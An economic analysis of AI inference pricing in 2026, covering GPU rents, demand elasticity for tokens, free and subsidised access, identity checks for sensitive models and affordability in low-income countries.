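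A better test of overcapacity is therefore whether rents cover full cost, not whether machines are busy. Rents for Blackwell chips still seemed to cover it by a wide margin. A B200 with its share of the server and cooling needs about 2 kilowatts, so a one-gigawatt data centre could run about 500,000 of them. Epoch AI estimates that such a data centre costs $8.5 billion a year, which works out at $1.94 per GPU-hour, or $2.97 if the servers last only three years. Newer chips and more expensive loans would raise both figures, but even twice the higher one is well below $10, the bottom of SpaceX's new range. On these numbers, the price cuts in November reduced very high profits and were not a sign of overcapacity.

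The companies that rent GPUs are in a weaker financial position than the companies that own them. Phillips argues that companies charge less for AI than it costs to provide, and that the gap is growing. If so, a GPU owner can earn a good profit from a customer that loses money on every token. If investors stopped covering those losses, demand for GPUs at current rents would fall, and some machines that had looked fully used would become surplus even if no more were built.

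### Whether a surplus caused the price cuts

Spare capacity should lower GPU rents and token prices together. The two prices have done so only in some periods:

| Period | GPU rents | Average token price | Evidence of a surplus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Late 2023 to 2024 | fell sharply | fell | possible, but rents stayed above estimated full cost |
| January to May 2026 | high, with capacity booked ahead | fell slightly | no |
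| June to mid-October 2026 | rose | fell by about half | no |
| November 2026 | newer chips fell from their peaks | fell further | some, over a few weeks |

Overcapacity is very unlikely to have caused the main price cuts of 2026, because OpenAI made its deepest cuts, in July and September, while GPU rents were still climbing. Competition is a better explanation. Woolf (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic cut their LLM prices by up to 80%*, cites OpenAI's own comparison of quality and cost per task, in which GPT-5.6 Luna would have lost to DeepSeek's V4-Pro without the July cut. Better software and hardware also made it easier for AI companies to afford low prices.

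A developer could have had idle GPUs while the market was short of them, but it would usually have earned more by renting them out at record prices than by selling very cheap tokens. That argument is weaker if its lease forbade subletting or if it wanted to keep the GPUs for later training. *The Token Price Became a Timetable* (paddo, 2026) describes OpenAI's August offers as a half-price discount at only two resellers and a list-price cut lasting exactly three months. These offers are consistent with either a modest surplus of GPUs at OpenAI or an ordinary sales campaign.

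DeepSeek, by contrast, raised its prices. On 16 August it replaced V4-Pro's flat rate with a timetable that charges twice as much on weekdays from 9am to noon and from 2pm to 6pm Beijing time. Even the off-peak rate, $1.98 per million output tokens, was more than double the price after May's cut. A company with idle machines all day would have little reason to charge more at certain hours, so the timetable suggests that DeepSeek was short of capacity during working hours and had some to spare at night.

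Spare capacity may have contributed to the fall in token prices in November. EconoTimes' *OpenRouter Paid Token Use Rose 44-Fold as Average Prices Fell* (2026) reports that use rose 39 per cent over the latest four-week comparison while spending stayed flat, which implies that the average price fell 28 per cent. The 9 per cent fall in B200 rents would explain less than a third of that, even if hosts had passed on all of it. The steeper fall in B300 rents could explain more, but only for hosts that pay current rents, and customers were also moving to cheaper models. By Silicon Data's measure, more than three-quarters of the fall in the average token price between late May and 21 November had happened by 22 October, before B200 and H200 rents peaked.

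## How buyers respond to cheaper tokens

When tokens get cheaper, a customer can use more of them, move to a better model or pay a smaller bill. If most customers choose the smaller bill, a price war does little to spread AI. Even when a seller's volume jumps after a price cut, some of the new business comes from its rivals.

### The market in 2025

Demirer and colleagues studied buyers on OpenRouter and on Microsoft's Azure cloud. They collected OpenRouter prices from July 2023 and daily token counts from January 2025, with separate counts for each host from April 2025. Microsoft, where two of them work, provided records of how much each business customer used each model between July 2023 and June 2025. OpenRouter's customers are mainly young companies that build apps, and nearly half of their recent tokens were used for programming. Azure probably has more large, established firms, but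 the only widely used models it offered at the time were OpenAI's.

The count of OpenRouter's inference hosts rose from 27 in November 2024 to 90 in December 2025, but it includes any that had since left. Competition was also uneven across models. In December 2025, 14 open-weight models had at least ten hosts each, while 137 had only one. The number of models has kept growing since then. The OECD counts 453 active text models in April 2026, up from 22 in January 2024.

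To compare open-weight and closed models of equal quality, Demirer and colleagues related the input prices of 152 models to their scores on a combined index of eight tests. In one version of the calculation, which also allows for a model's age and developer, the result is

open-weight price ÷ closed price = e^(−2.00) ≈ 0.135

The open-weight equivalent of a closed model that costs $3 per million input tokens would therefore cost about 41 cents, a discount of 87 per cent. Other versions give discounts of 85 to 91 per cent, which is why the paper's headline figure is 90 per cent.

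Despite that discount, the paper's introduction puts open-weight models' share of OpenRouter tokens at "consistently below 30%". But its detailed results show the share rising from about 25 per cent in January 2025 to 45 per cent in August, then returning to 25 per cent by December, after xAI released a cheap closed model for programming.

Buyers in 2025 mostly took advantage of falling prices by moving to better models, according to a shorter 2026 version of the study, published in the *Journal of Economic Perspectives* and quoted by asator in *LLMs werden radikal billiger*. The test score of the model behind the median token rose from 0.30 to 0.44 during 2025, while the average price paid stayed fairly stable, at about $1 per million tokens for input and $2 to $4 for output. These averages leave out discounts for cached tokens. The pattern ended in 2026, when the average price fell by more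 than half.

In December 2025, buyers got nine-tenths of their tokens from models scoring about 0.6 or less, although the best available scored above 0.7. Willingness to pay varied with the task. Customers working on search-engine optimisation paid an average of $1.40 per million input tokens, while those translating text paid 17 cents.

### Why buyers kept choosing closed models

*The Latent Role of Open Models in the AI Economy* (Nagle and Yue, 2025) also used OpenRouter data and found that closed models accounted for an average of 80 per cent of tokens and over 95 per cent of revenue. Closed models cost about six times as much per token as open models, yet scored only about 10 per cent higher on major tests.

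Nagle and Yue then looked for cases where a customer used a closed model although an open-weight one was both cheaper and better on the tests. If all these customers had switched to the better model, they would have saved $104 million to $146 million on OpenRouter in 2025, or 57 to 80 per cent of all spending there. Applying a savings rate of about 70 per cent to an estimated $35.1 billion market gives potential savings of $24.8 billion. Other estimates of market size and other ways of matching models give $20.1 billion to $48.3 billion.

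The figure for the whole market is much less reliable than the one for OpenRouter, which handled just under 1 per cent of it. Customers who buy directly from OpenAI or Anthropic may have negotiated discounts, or may need features that OpenRouter's customers do not. The savings are also real only if the tests measure everything that matters to the buyer. If a closed model makes fewer mistakes on a company's own documents, paying six times as much may be sensible.

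Nagle and Yue suggest that switching costs, brand trust and reluctance to use foreign models may explain the choices, but they cannot separate these causes. The Azure records suggest that habit or switching costs matter. The share of firms using more than one model in a month rose from about 25 per cent in mid-2023 to 50 per cent two years later, but most of those firms still relied on one model for over 90 per cent of their use. They seem to have been trying alternatives without moving much work to them.

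OpenRouter's customers have since become far more willing to switch. According to Tunguz, an investor who follows the market, a mid-2026 snapshot showed open-weight models producing 69 per cent of the tokens from models identified as open or closed. Their use jumped when new ones came out, which suggests that better open-weight models won over many buyers whom low prices alone had not.

### What happens when one host cuts its price

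Simply comparing prices with sales gives a misleading elasticity, because good models are both expensive and popular. Demirer and colleagues avoid this by comparing hosts that run the same open-weight model. Their main equation is, in simplified form,

ln(tokens) = β × ln(price) + speed, delay and context length + model-and-day effect + host-and-model effect

The model-and-day effect removes anything that changes demand for a model across all its hosts, such as good publicity. The host-and-model effect removes lasting differences between hosts, such as a better reputation. This leaves the change in a host's sales when its price moves relative to other hosts' prices. The elasticity is β without its minus sign.

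The researchers ran three versions on 32,539 daily observations. The intervals below follow from their standard errors.

| What the comparison allows for | Elasticity | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Date only | 0.55 | 0.37 to 0.73 |
| Date and model | 1.08 | 0.71 to 1.45 |
| Model on each day, and host of each model | 1.11 | 0.68 to 1.54 |

At an elasticity of 1.11, a host that cuts its price by 10 per cent sells about 12 per cent more tokens and earns about 1 per cent more revenue. The estimate's interval extends well below one, so the data do not show whether revenue rises or falls.

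For the market as a whole, the response must be smaller. Suppose ten hosts charge the same price and each receives a tenth of the requests. One of them halves its price. OpenRouter's default routing, which weights hosts by one over the square of their price, now sends it 31 per cent of the requests. Its sales have tripled, which implies an elasticity of about 1.6, yet customers have not bought a single extra token. For small price changes, routing alone produces an elasticity of

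2 × (1 − s)

where s is the host's share of the requests. For a host with a tenth of them, that is 1.8. Customers can override the default by choosing a particular host, which weakens the effect, but some of the measured response is software dividing up the same demand. Demirer and colleagues acknowledge this, and conclude that in the short run cheaper tokens are unlikely to raise total spending.

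The long-run response could be larger, since a company may need months to decide what to do with cheap AI and build software around it. Electrified factories took a generation to rearrange their floors around separate motors, according to a passage quoted in asator's *KI ist anders*. Hospitals that adopt AI diagnosis have to redesign their procedures, retrain staff and obtain regulatory clearance. Researchers can learn almost nothing from daily price changes about purchases that follow such slow decisions.

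### The GPT-5.6 discounts

A sale in the summer of 2026 came closer to an experiment. OpenAI launched three versions of GPT-5.6 on 9 July. From 27 July to 14 August, OpenRouter's customers could buy two of them, Terra and Luna, at half price, while the most expensive, Sol, stayed at full price. OpenRouter's *GPT 5.6 Discounts & Jevons Paradox* compares daily use before, during and after the sale.

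A complication arose on 30 July, when OpenAI's list-price cut of roughly 80 per cent for Luna took effect, along with one of 20 per cent for Terra. Axios' *OpenAI cuts GPT-5.6 prices* (2026) notes that such cuts often come months after a launch, whereas these came after three weeks. Customers on OpenRouter therefore paid these shares of the launch price:

| Period | Terra | Luna | Sol |
|---|---|---|---|
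| 9–26 July | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 27–29 July | 50% | 50% | 100% |
| 30 July–14 August | 40% | 10% | 100% |
| 15–16 August | 80% | 20% | 100% |

Average daily use during the sale was 5.6 times its earlier level for Terra and 13.8 times for Luna. Sol's rose by only 11 per cent, from 71.2 billion tokens a day to 79.1 billion, then jumped when its own half-price offer began on 17 August. That sequence would be hard to explain without a strong response to price.

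OpenRouter does not report what customers spent, but we can estimate it roughly from the lowest prices. Luna's use rose 13.8-fold at a tenth of the price, which would raise spending on it by 38 per cent. Spending on Terra would more than double. After subtracting the growth that Sol also had, the implied elasticities are about 1.1 for Luna and 1.8 for Terra. Allowing for the smaller discount in the first three days would raise both estimates slightly.

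These figures describe demand for only two of the many models customers could choose from. Terra and Luna's share of all tokens on OpenRouter rose from 0.7 to 7.8 per cent. Other developers' models lost 5.3 percentage points and OpenAI's other models lost 1.9, so OpenRouter concludes that about three-quarters of the gain came from outside OpenAI. But shares always add up to 100 per cent, so a model that attracted only new work would still reduce every other model's share.

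The published data don't show whether Terra and Luna's gain came from new demand or from switching, because that depends on how much people would have used other models without the sale. OpenRouter says that use of other developers' models rose gently. Suppose total use rose from 100 units to 110, which is roughly what its figures for OpenAI imply. Terra and Luna together would have gone from 0.7 units to 8.6, and everything else from 99.3 to 101.4. If everything else would have stayed at 99.3 without the sale, all of Terra and Luna's gain was new demand. If it would have grown by 11 per cent, as Sol did, it would have reached 110.2, and switching would explain their entire gain.

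Even the tokens that were new to OpenRouter may not have added to total demand, because the half-price offer gave customers who normally buy from OpenAI a reason to buy through OpenRouter for three weeks.

After the sale, 32 per cent of the more than 100,000 customers who had used Terra or Luna continued to use them, and total daily use was 38 per cent higher than during the sale. This is limited evidence that cheap access creates lasting habits, because Luna still cost 80 per cent less than at launch and the follow-up lasted only six days. In its summary on social media, OpenRouter also attributed the higher volume mostly to "a few whales", meaning very large customers.

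### A worked example from November 2026

Marketplace totals avoid the problem of switching between models, though they create others. EconoTimes reports that paid token use rose 79 per cent from October to November while the average price fell 39 per cent. Together these changes imply

1.79 × 0.61 = 1.09

or 9 per cent more spending. The reported figure is 8 per cent, a difference that rounding can explain. The same numbers seem to give an elasticity:

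ln(1.79) ÷ ln(1 ÷ 0.61) = 1.18

This would be a true elasticity only if lower prices had caused all the extra use, but much of it probably had other causes. Software agents now produce 80 per cent of OpenRouter's tokens, and their traffic has grown 37-fold since February, according to a survey report summarised in 观察者网's *美国企业开源模型账单，89%付给中国AI* (2026). If token use would have risen 40 per cent in November anyway, lower prices explain only the remaining 28 per cent, and the elasticity falls to 0.5.

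The average price can also fall without anyone cutting a price. If existing customers keep buying 100 million tokens at $1 per million, while others start running agents that use 79 million tokens at 12 cents per million, use rises 79 per cent and the average price falls 39 per cent. These are the same changes as in November, but no customer has responded to a price cut.

Tencent released Hy4 Flash on 16 November at 0.5 yuan per million input tokens and 2 yuan per million output tokens (roughly 7 and 28 cents). 宋 (2026) reports in *是美国的11.9倍！中国AI大模型周调用量环比增近50%* that by the last full week of the month it was the second most used model on OpenRouter, with 26.6 trillion tokens. One DeepSeek model handled 100 trillion of the week's 252 trillion tokens, about as many as OpenRouter had processed in all of 2025.

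Over longer periods the same calculation gives unstable results. EconoTimes puts its elasticity measure for OpenRouter at 5.5 in the second quarter of 2026 and 1.2 in the fourth. Between the weeks of 5 January and 16 November, paid use rose 44-fold and the average price fell 83 per cent, which implies an elasticity of 2.1. Buyers are unlikely to have become so much less sensitive to price within six months. The high figures more likely come from periods when use grew quickly for reasons unrelated to price.

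### Flat bills at American businesses

Spending on OpenRouter rose 7.6-fold over those ten months, but part of that growth came from customers joining OpenRouter or moving work to it. Ramp sees the bills of American businesses that buy directly from OpenAI and Anthropic. Phillips reports that Ramp found these businesses' spending on tokens stayed flat in August and September even as their use increased.

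Similarly, in October, token spending rose 2.1 per cent at OpenAI and 0.5 per cent at Anthropic, while the average price fell 21 per cent over about a month, according to *New Fronts in the AI Trade Part 1* (Kharazian, 2026). Those figures imply that businesses used almost 30 per cent more tokens for nearly the same money.

Spending may be flat because companies set their AI budgets in dollars and use whatever the money buys, or because some companies are cutting their bills while others find new uses. There are signs of both cuts and new uses. Ramp has heard from businesses that now make cheaper models the default for their staff. Between June and October, customer service rose from 0.8 per cent to 13.3 per cent of the spending that Ramp could assign to a department. Kharazian, Ramp's lead economist, thinks this kind of work suits fast, cheap models, so lower prices may have helped to create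 it.

One per cent of businesses provide 80 per cent of OpenAI's and Anthropic's revenue, and most of them are investor-backed firms in technology, finance and technical services. In October the top 1 per cent spent a median of $10,200 per employee on AI, compared with $16.32 at the typical firm. Halving token prices could save a heavy user thousands of dollars per employee each month, but would save the typical firm at most about $8 per employee. Token prices therefore probably do not limit the typical firm's use of AI.

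### How many buyers use open-weight models

Estimates of open-weight use in 2026 range from nearly 70 per cent to less than 4. Apart from Tunguz's figure for OpenRouter, the main ones come from four sources:

- Vercel, which gives developers access to many models, found that open-weight models processed 56 per cent of its tokens in August, as reported by Kitson (2026), in *Open weight models process majority of AI tokens for the first time*.
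- Databricks publishes an index based on thousands of companies that send their AI requests through its software. Blake (2026), in *Open-Weight AI Model Use Quadrupled in Enterprises*, reports that the open-weight share of tokens rose from 7.3 per cent in July to 30.9 per cent in November.
- Menlo Ventures' *2026* (2026), the survey report that 观察者网 summarises, gives an open-weight share of 19 per cent, up from 11 per cent a year earlier. It draws on a September survey of 400 Americans who make AI purchasing decisions for their companies. Menlo is an investor in Anthropic, so it has an interest in the success of closed models.
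- Ramp found that 3.6 per cent of businesses used open-weight models in August, or 6.4 per cent of those that spent anything on AI.

Ramp's figure is the only one that counts businesses instead of tokens, which explains much of the gap. In a group of 100 businesses, 96 might use a billion tokens each on a closed model, while the other four run agents on an open-weight model and use 50 billion each. Only 4 per cent of the businesses would use open-weight models, but those models would process 68 per cent of the tokens. At Menlo's average prices of 13 cents per million tokens for open-weight models and 70 cents for closed ones, open-weight models would receive 28 per cent of the spending.

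OpenRouter and Vercel also have different customers from Ramp. Developers use the two marketplaces to compare and switch models, whereas a company satisfied with Claude can buy it directly from Anthropic and never appear in either marketplace's data. OpenRouter also serves customers worldwide, while Ramp covers American businesses.

Ramp's measure could be too high or too low. It counts payments to platforms that offer open-weight models, and Ramp thinks the true share is lower because some of those customers may use the platforms only for closed models. But the measure would miss companies that run an open-weight model on their own machines, rent one through a large cloud provider, or buy software built on one. For example, the programming company Cursor has based its product on a Chinese open-weight model, according to 观察者网, so its customers may use that model without paying a platform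 that hosts it.

Even allowing for its errors, Ramp's measure rose far more slowly than marketplace volumes. Fortune (2026) reports that the share of AI-spending businesses paying these marketplaces rose from 4.5 per cent in January to 6.1 per cent in July. OpenRouter's paid token use grew 44-fold between January and November. Most of the extra tokens therefore probably came from heavier use by a fairly small group of customers, many of them running agents, and far fewer came from businesses that had previously found AI too expensive.

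## Who pays for free and subsidised access, and who can use it

Most people who use AI chat services pay nothing. ChatGPT has more than 1.2 billion weekly users, according to OpenAI's *ChatGPT Ads expands to 26 new countries*, published in October. *ChatGPT付费用户5000万多吗？* (数码速览, August 2026) put paying subscribers at about 50 million, or roughly 5 per cent of weekly users at the time. Employers probably pay for some of those subscriptions, since 28 per cent of corporate spending on OpenAI's chat products in February went through personal plans, according to Ramp data cited in Axios' *Don't get used to cheap AI*.

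Lower token prices help free users only if the provider spends the saving on them, for example by raising usage limits or offering a better model.

### What free users get

Engadget's *ChatGPT* (2026) reports that in the week of 10 August, OpenAI lifted the limit on text chats for free accounts and for Go, a low-cost subscription. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Free Tier FAQ* now says everyday text messages are unlimited, subject to safeguards against abuse. Free users can also search the web and ask the model to think for longer. Image creation, file uploads and data analysis have separate limits, and users must continue in a new chat when a conversation gets too long.

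The free model is the smallest in its family. The FAQ still named GPT-5.6 Luna in early December, although free users had been given the newer GPT-6 Luna from 8 October, according to OpenAI's *ChatGPT release notes* (2026). Most paid plans use GPT-6 Sol in ordinary chats. Sol's list price is $2 per million input tokens, ten times that of GPT-5.6 Luna, which gives a rough idea of how much cheaper the free model is to provide.

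The gap between free and paid access is wider for agents. TechRepublic's *What Is Free on ChatGPT in 2026?* lists limited access to ChatGPT Work, OpenAI's tool for longer tasks, among the free features. But when OpenAI launched its always-on agents, called dots, in September, it offered them only to adults on its more expensive plans. Pro subscribers in the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the UK could not get them. That month, Anthropic began merging its agent Cowork with the Claude chat app, starting with Pro and Max subscribers.

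OpenAI introduced unlimited free text 11 days after it cut Luna's list price by 80 per cent. The timing suggests that cheaper inference helped widen free access, though OpenAI also had reason to want more messages because it can show advertisements alongside them.

### Who covers the cost

Investors, paying customers, advertisers or a parent company's other business can fund free use, but it is hard to say which of them pays for a particular chat.

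OpenAI had revenue of $13.07 billion and costs of $34 billion in 2025, according to audited documents described in *OpenAI's leaked financials reveal soaring losses as it prepares to go public* (Tolomia, 2026). Investors had to cover the gap, but more than half of the costs, $19.18 billion, went on research and development. TechSpot reports that the cost of revenue, which normally includes running models for customers, was $7.5 billion. Sacra, a research firm, puts inference costs higher, at $8.4 billion, perhaps because OpenAI records some of the computing for free users under another heading, such as marketing.

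Either figure is well below revenue, so one could say that customers paid for all the chats, including the free ones, and investors paid for the research. One could equally say that investors paid for the free chats and customers paid for the research. The future of free access depends on what OpenAI would cut if investors stopped paying. OpenAI plans to rely on investors for years. Sacra cites a Financial Times report that the company expects to spend $278 billion more than it takes in from 2026 to 2030.

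Anthropic relies more on paying customers. It had positive cash flow of $3.9 billion in the first half of 2026 and still has $131 billion of the $141 billion it has raised, according to *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026). *Claude Opus 5.5 cuts cost per task 40%, Anthropic IPO filing says* (Rijo, 2026) reports that the filing never mentions advertising. Anthropic also has far fewer casual users to support. EMARKETER's *Anthropic files to go public, testing investor appetite for enterprise AI* forecasts that 5.4 per cent of American internet users will use Claude weekly in 2026, compared with 21.8 per cent for Gemini and 30 per cent for ChatGPT.

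Advertising has grown quickly since OpenAI introduced it in February. OpenAI's *A milestone in expanding access to AI* (2026) announced at the end of August that ads were bringing in money at a rate of $1 billion a year and helping to keep the free tier available. EconoTimes' *Sarah Friar Says ChatGPT Ads Reached $3 Billion Annualized Run Rate* (2026) reports a rate of $2 billion before the holiday shopping season and $3 billion after Cyber Monday on 30 November. These rates extrapolate revenue from a short period to a full year, so a busy shopping day can inflate them. For comparison, OpenAI expects total revenue of about $35 billion in 2026.

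OpenAI doesn't show ads to accounts it identifies as belonging to people under 18. In some places, it also offers adults a free version without ads, which has fewer messages a day and no image tools. The difference between this version and the free one with ads shows roughly how much OpenAI thinks a user's attention is worth.

Companies with another large business can pay for free AI out of its profits. They may gain even if the AI product loses money, because a free assistant can keep people using their other services. 许's *补贴→Token计费→降价！OpenAI打响价格战，Token经济学拐点将至？* describes Google giving students 15 months of its paid Gemini plan, Baidu making its main models free, and ByteDance launching its Doubao models at 99.3 per cent below the usual industry price. Suppliers can also subsidise users. Axios notes that Microsoft reportedly sells computing to OpenAI below market rates, so some of ChatGPT's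 costs may fall on Microsoft's shareholders.

### What a free user costs

OpenAI expects to spend $14.1 billion on inference in 2026, according to Sacra. If 50 million of ChatGPT's 1.2 billion weekly users pay, 1.15 billion do not. Published estimates tend to combine spending on the two groups. For example, Epoch AI's *Can AI companies become profitable?* estimates that inference for free and paying users together cost $4 billion while GPT-5 was OpenAI's main model. The table therefore uses three assumptions about free users' share of inference spending.

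| Free users' share of inference cost | Yearly cost per free user | Covered by ads at $2 billion a year | Covered by ads at $3 billion a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | $3.07 | 57% | 85% |
| 50% | $6.13 | 28% | 43% |
| 75% | $9.20 | 19% | 28% |

Even in the most expensive case, a free user costs less than 80 cents a month, or $9.60 a year. Advertising brings in $1.74 to $2.61 a year per free user. That covers part of the cost in every case, but most of it only if free users use a small share of the computing.

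Token prices imply a lower cost. Suppose someone sends 1,000 messages a year, or about 20 a week, and each uses 1,500 input tokens, including earlier parts of the conversation, and 400 output tokens. At GPT-5.6 Luna's list prices, the input costs 30 cents a year and the output 48 cents, or 78 cents in total. Advertising at the pre-holiday rate would bring in enough to cover twice that amount.

The two methods give such different results partly because the second leaves out images, file analysis, web searches and long reasoning. Luna's list price may also be below its cost, and people used more expensive models earlier in the year. The low cost of plain text helps explain why OpenAI could remove the limit on messages while keeping limits on images and files. If these numbers are roughly right, advertising could pay for unlimited text chat on a small model without investors' money, but it could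 not yet pay for free use of agents that work for hours.

### Subsidies inside subscriptions

A flat monthly fee can hide a similar subsidy. Suppose ten people each pay $20 a month. Nine of them each use $8 worth of computing, and one uses $100 worth. The company collects $200 and spends $172, so it makes a profit even though the light users subsidise the heavy one. If two of the light users start running agents and also use $100 each, the company's costs rise to $356 and it loses $156.

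Programming tools reached that point first. 许 cites a report, probably from 2023, that Microsoft was losing more than $20 a month on the average subscriber to GitHub Copilot, its programming assistant, and up to $80 on the heaviest users. Agents have since widened the gap between users. Anthropic's documentation puts the average cost of its programming agent, Claude Code, at $13 per developer per working day, according to 许, or about $270 a month. Rijo reports that companies pay an average of less than $75 a month for each employee who uses Claude Enterprise for other work.

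GitHub (2026) explained its move to metered billing on 1 June in these terms. A short question and an agent session lasting hours could cost the user the same, and GitHub was absorbing much of the difference. Prices stayed the same, but each plan now includes credits equal to its price, which the user spends at the published token rates:

| Copilot plan | Monthly price | Included credits | Credits from June to August |
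|---|---|---|---|
| Pro | $10 | $10 | $10 |
| Pro+ | $39 | $39 | $39 |
| Business, per user | $19 | $19 | $30 |
| Enterprise, per user | $39 | $39 | $70 |

Simple code completion doesn't use credits. Under the old allowance, subscribers who ran out could continue with a cheaper model, but now they have to buy more credits or stop. Companies can pool credits among employees, so light users still pay for heavy ones within the same firm. 许 reports that Reddit users estimated a single agent session could cost $30 to $40, more than a month of Business credits.

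The change also ties what subscribers get to token prices. Halving a model's token rates doubles what $10 buys under Copilot's new plans, whereas a company selling a flat plan can keep the saving when tokens get cheaper. Subscribers therefore now gain directly from a price war, but they also get less for their money when token prices rise.

Not every company has followed GitHub. OpenAI doubled the agent use included in its $100 and $500 monthly plans on 29 October and cancelled a planned cut for $200 subscribers. Companies can cut such allowances just as quickly, and Anthropic's filing lists changing usage limits among the risks to its business. In March, Axios quoted a software executive who expected AI companies to raise prices when they went public. Token prices have mostly fallen since, but the end of Copilot's flat rate greatly raised the price for its heaviest users.

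### Five routes to a capable model

If one provider refuses someone, that person may still be able to get a capable model another way. The alternatives differ in cost and in how much control anyone has over the user.

| Route | Cost to the user | Evidence of identity | Who can see misuse | Who can cut off access |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Free app without an account | Nothing | None, though the provider sees a network address and device details | The provider, which cannot easily link one visit to the next | The provider, until the user returns from another address |
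| Free account | Nothing, apart from ads and limits | Usually an email address or phone number | The provider, across the account's history | The provider, until the user opens another account |
| Paid metered access | About $0.10 to $8 per million input tokens at OpenAI's and Anthropic's list prices | Payment details and sometimes an identity document | The developer or the cloud company that resells the model | The developer or the cloud company |
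| Third-party host of an open-weight model | Often less than $1 per million input tokens, sometimes nothing | Varies by host, usually an email address and payment details | The host and any marketplace, if they keep and check records | The host or marketplace, but other hosts offer the same model |
| One's own hardware | The machine and its electricity | Whatever the hardware seller asks for | Nobody else | Nobody, once the user has the parameters |

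OpenAI opened ChatGPT to people without accounts in April 2024. A provider can still block a harmful request from someone without an account, but it cannot reliably recognise that person if they return. A company that hosts open-weight models may know exactly who its customers are, but a customer it bans can buy access to the same model from another host within minutes.

Running a model on one's own hardware gives the most privacy, but few people can run the best open-weight models at home. DeepSeek's R1 has 671 billion parameters, which take up 671 gigabytes at one byte each. An H100 holds 80 gigabytes, so the model needs at least nine. Renting nine at the late-November price of $2.95 per GPU per hour would cost about $27 an hour. The rental company would know who paid but would not normally read the prompts. Smaller models run on an ordinary computer but are less capable.

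Cheaper GPUs would mostly help people using the last two routes, where developers have the least control. Free accounts give far more people access to capable models, but the provider can still watch for abuse and intervene.

### Checks for sensitive uses

Developers ask for more evidence about users when a model could do more harm. In 2025, OpenAI began requiring a government-issued identity document from organisations that wanted metered access to some of its advanced models. Its life-sciences model, GPT-Rosalind, requires a separate approval. OpenAI's academic plan gives approved laboratories at American universities up to 30 ChatGPT accounts free for up to a year, but they still need the separate approval to use Rosalind.

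Anthropic has used the same approach with its most capable models. Mythos 5.1 had the same underlying model as Fable 5.1 but different safeguards, according to Sacra, and Anthropic offered it only through trusted programmes for cybersecurity and life-sciences work. OpenAI lets customers of its code-scanning service use its Daybreak Blue models only inside that service, where the models look for flaws in the customers' own software.

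These programmes show that identity checks can widen access as well as narrow it. A developer that cannot identify its users has to refuse a dangerous-looking question from everyone, including the vaccine researcher who needs the answer. If it can verify the researcher, it can answer that laboratory and still refuse others. But people whom institutions already recognise benefit first. The Rosalind academic plan is open only to American universities, so an equally careful laboratory in Nairobi cannot apply.

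Companies can check who is eligible without asking for documents. To decide who is too young for advertisements, OpenAI considers the age a person states, how old the account is, when and how the person uses it, and the general topics they discuss. This saves people from uploading a passport, but the company has to study their behaviour and will sometimes guess wrong.

### The argument over anonymous access

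People tell chatbots things they would not tell a neighbour. ChatGPT users can now connect their health records and, in the United States, their bank accounts and credit scores. OpenAI also keeps a history of sign-ins with times, locations and devices. Adding a verified name would make a leak of these records much more harmful. Hiding a chat on the user's own phone doesn't remove that risk. OpenAI's locked chats, for instance, disappear from the ordinary chat list, but the company retains them under the same rules as before.

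The danger is greater where a government punishes dissent. Someone who asks how to avoid censorship, or whether their sexuality is legal, has good reason not to give a name that officials could demand from the provider. Refugees may have no valid documents, and many poorer people have no bank card. Companies can accept other payment services, as OpenAI did in October when it began accepting Vietnam's MoMo, but a payment account still identifies its user.

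Banning someone from an anonymous service has little effect. A provider that cannot link a person's requests may also miss an attack in which every question looks harmless by itself. A verified identity gives investigators a lead after a serious crime. These are strong reasons to check people before giving them a model that could help with a pathogen, but much weaker reasons to check everyone who wants help with a letter.

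Suppose an identity check turns away the 1 per cent of honest users who lack suitable documents. If OpenAI applied it to all 1.2 billion ChatGPT users, and one in 100,000 intended serious harm, it would exclude about 12 million honest people to screen 12,000 dangerous ones, or 1,000 for each dangerous person. If a developer applied the same check to 100,000 applicants for a specialised biology model, and one in 1,000 was dangerous, it would exclude about 1,000 honest people to screen 100 dangerous ones, or 10 for each. These shares are invented, but a check should generally be more worthwhile on a sensitive model, because the model attracts a higher proportion of dangerous users and they can do more damage with it.

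There is little direct evidence that such checks deter abuse. Developers have reported misuse by account holders and large-scale copying through false accounts, so some people get past the checks, but the reports cannot show how many others gave up. A better test would compare abuse before and after a developer introduced a check, and track whether the people it stopped moved to another service.

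In theory, identity checks should deter abuse that needs many accounts more than abuse that needs only one. Suppose a false account costs 50 cents and lasts for 500 requests before the provider bans it. A fraudster who needs a million requests spends $1,000 on accounts. If an identity check raises the price of a false account to $25, the fraudster must spend $50,000, which may be more than the fraud earns. Someone who wants ten answers about a weapon needs only one account and pays $25, so the model's refusals and the provider's monitoring matter more in that case than the price of a false identity.

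Cheap hosting of open-weight models weakens identity checks on closed models, except where the closed models are substantially better at the harmful task. If an open-weight model can do the same task, a person who fails the check can pay a host a few dollars to use that model instead.

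## Usage data and field trials in low- and middle-income countries

A paid AI account takes a much larger share of income in a poor country than in a rich one. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google generally charge for tokens in US dollars, at one rate worldwide. The table compares three yearly costs with GDP per head, which in 2024 was about $86,000 in the United States, $2,700 in India and $2,200 in Kenya, according to the World Bank.

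| Yearly cost | United States | India | Kenya |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 short text messages to GPT-5.6 Luna, paid by the token ($0.78) | under 0.001% | 0.03% | 0.04% |
| A $20 monthly subscription ($240) | 0.3% | 8.9% | 10.9% |
| Average use of the programming agent Claude Code (about $3,240) | 3.8% | 120% | 147% |

Most people earn less than GDP per head, so these shares understate the burden. Text chat with a small model is still so cheap that its token price can deter hardly anyone. A $20 monthly subscription, however, takes the same share of GDP per head in India as one of about $640 would in the United States. Agents cost even more. If token prices halved, average use of Claude Code would still cost almost three-quarters of Kenya's GDP per head, so only people whose employers or clients pay for it are likely to benefit.

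Companies can set subscription prices country by country. ChatGPT Go costs 399 rupees a month in India, according to Prokerala's *ChatGPT to run ads in India for users of Free, Go tiers*. At 90 rupees to the dollar, that is about $53 a year, or 2 per cent of India's GDP per head.

### Why some languages use more tokens

A tokeniser is a program that divides text into tokens. It starts from individual bytes and assigns a single token to sequences that occur often in a sample of text. The samples have usually been mostly English, so a common English word often becomes one token. In the standard encoding, a Latin letter takes one byte and a Hindi or Amharic character takes three, so a Hindi word that was rare in the sample can split into many tokens. Swahili uses Latin letters, but its words also split if the sample contained little Swahili.

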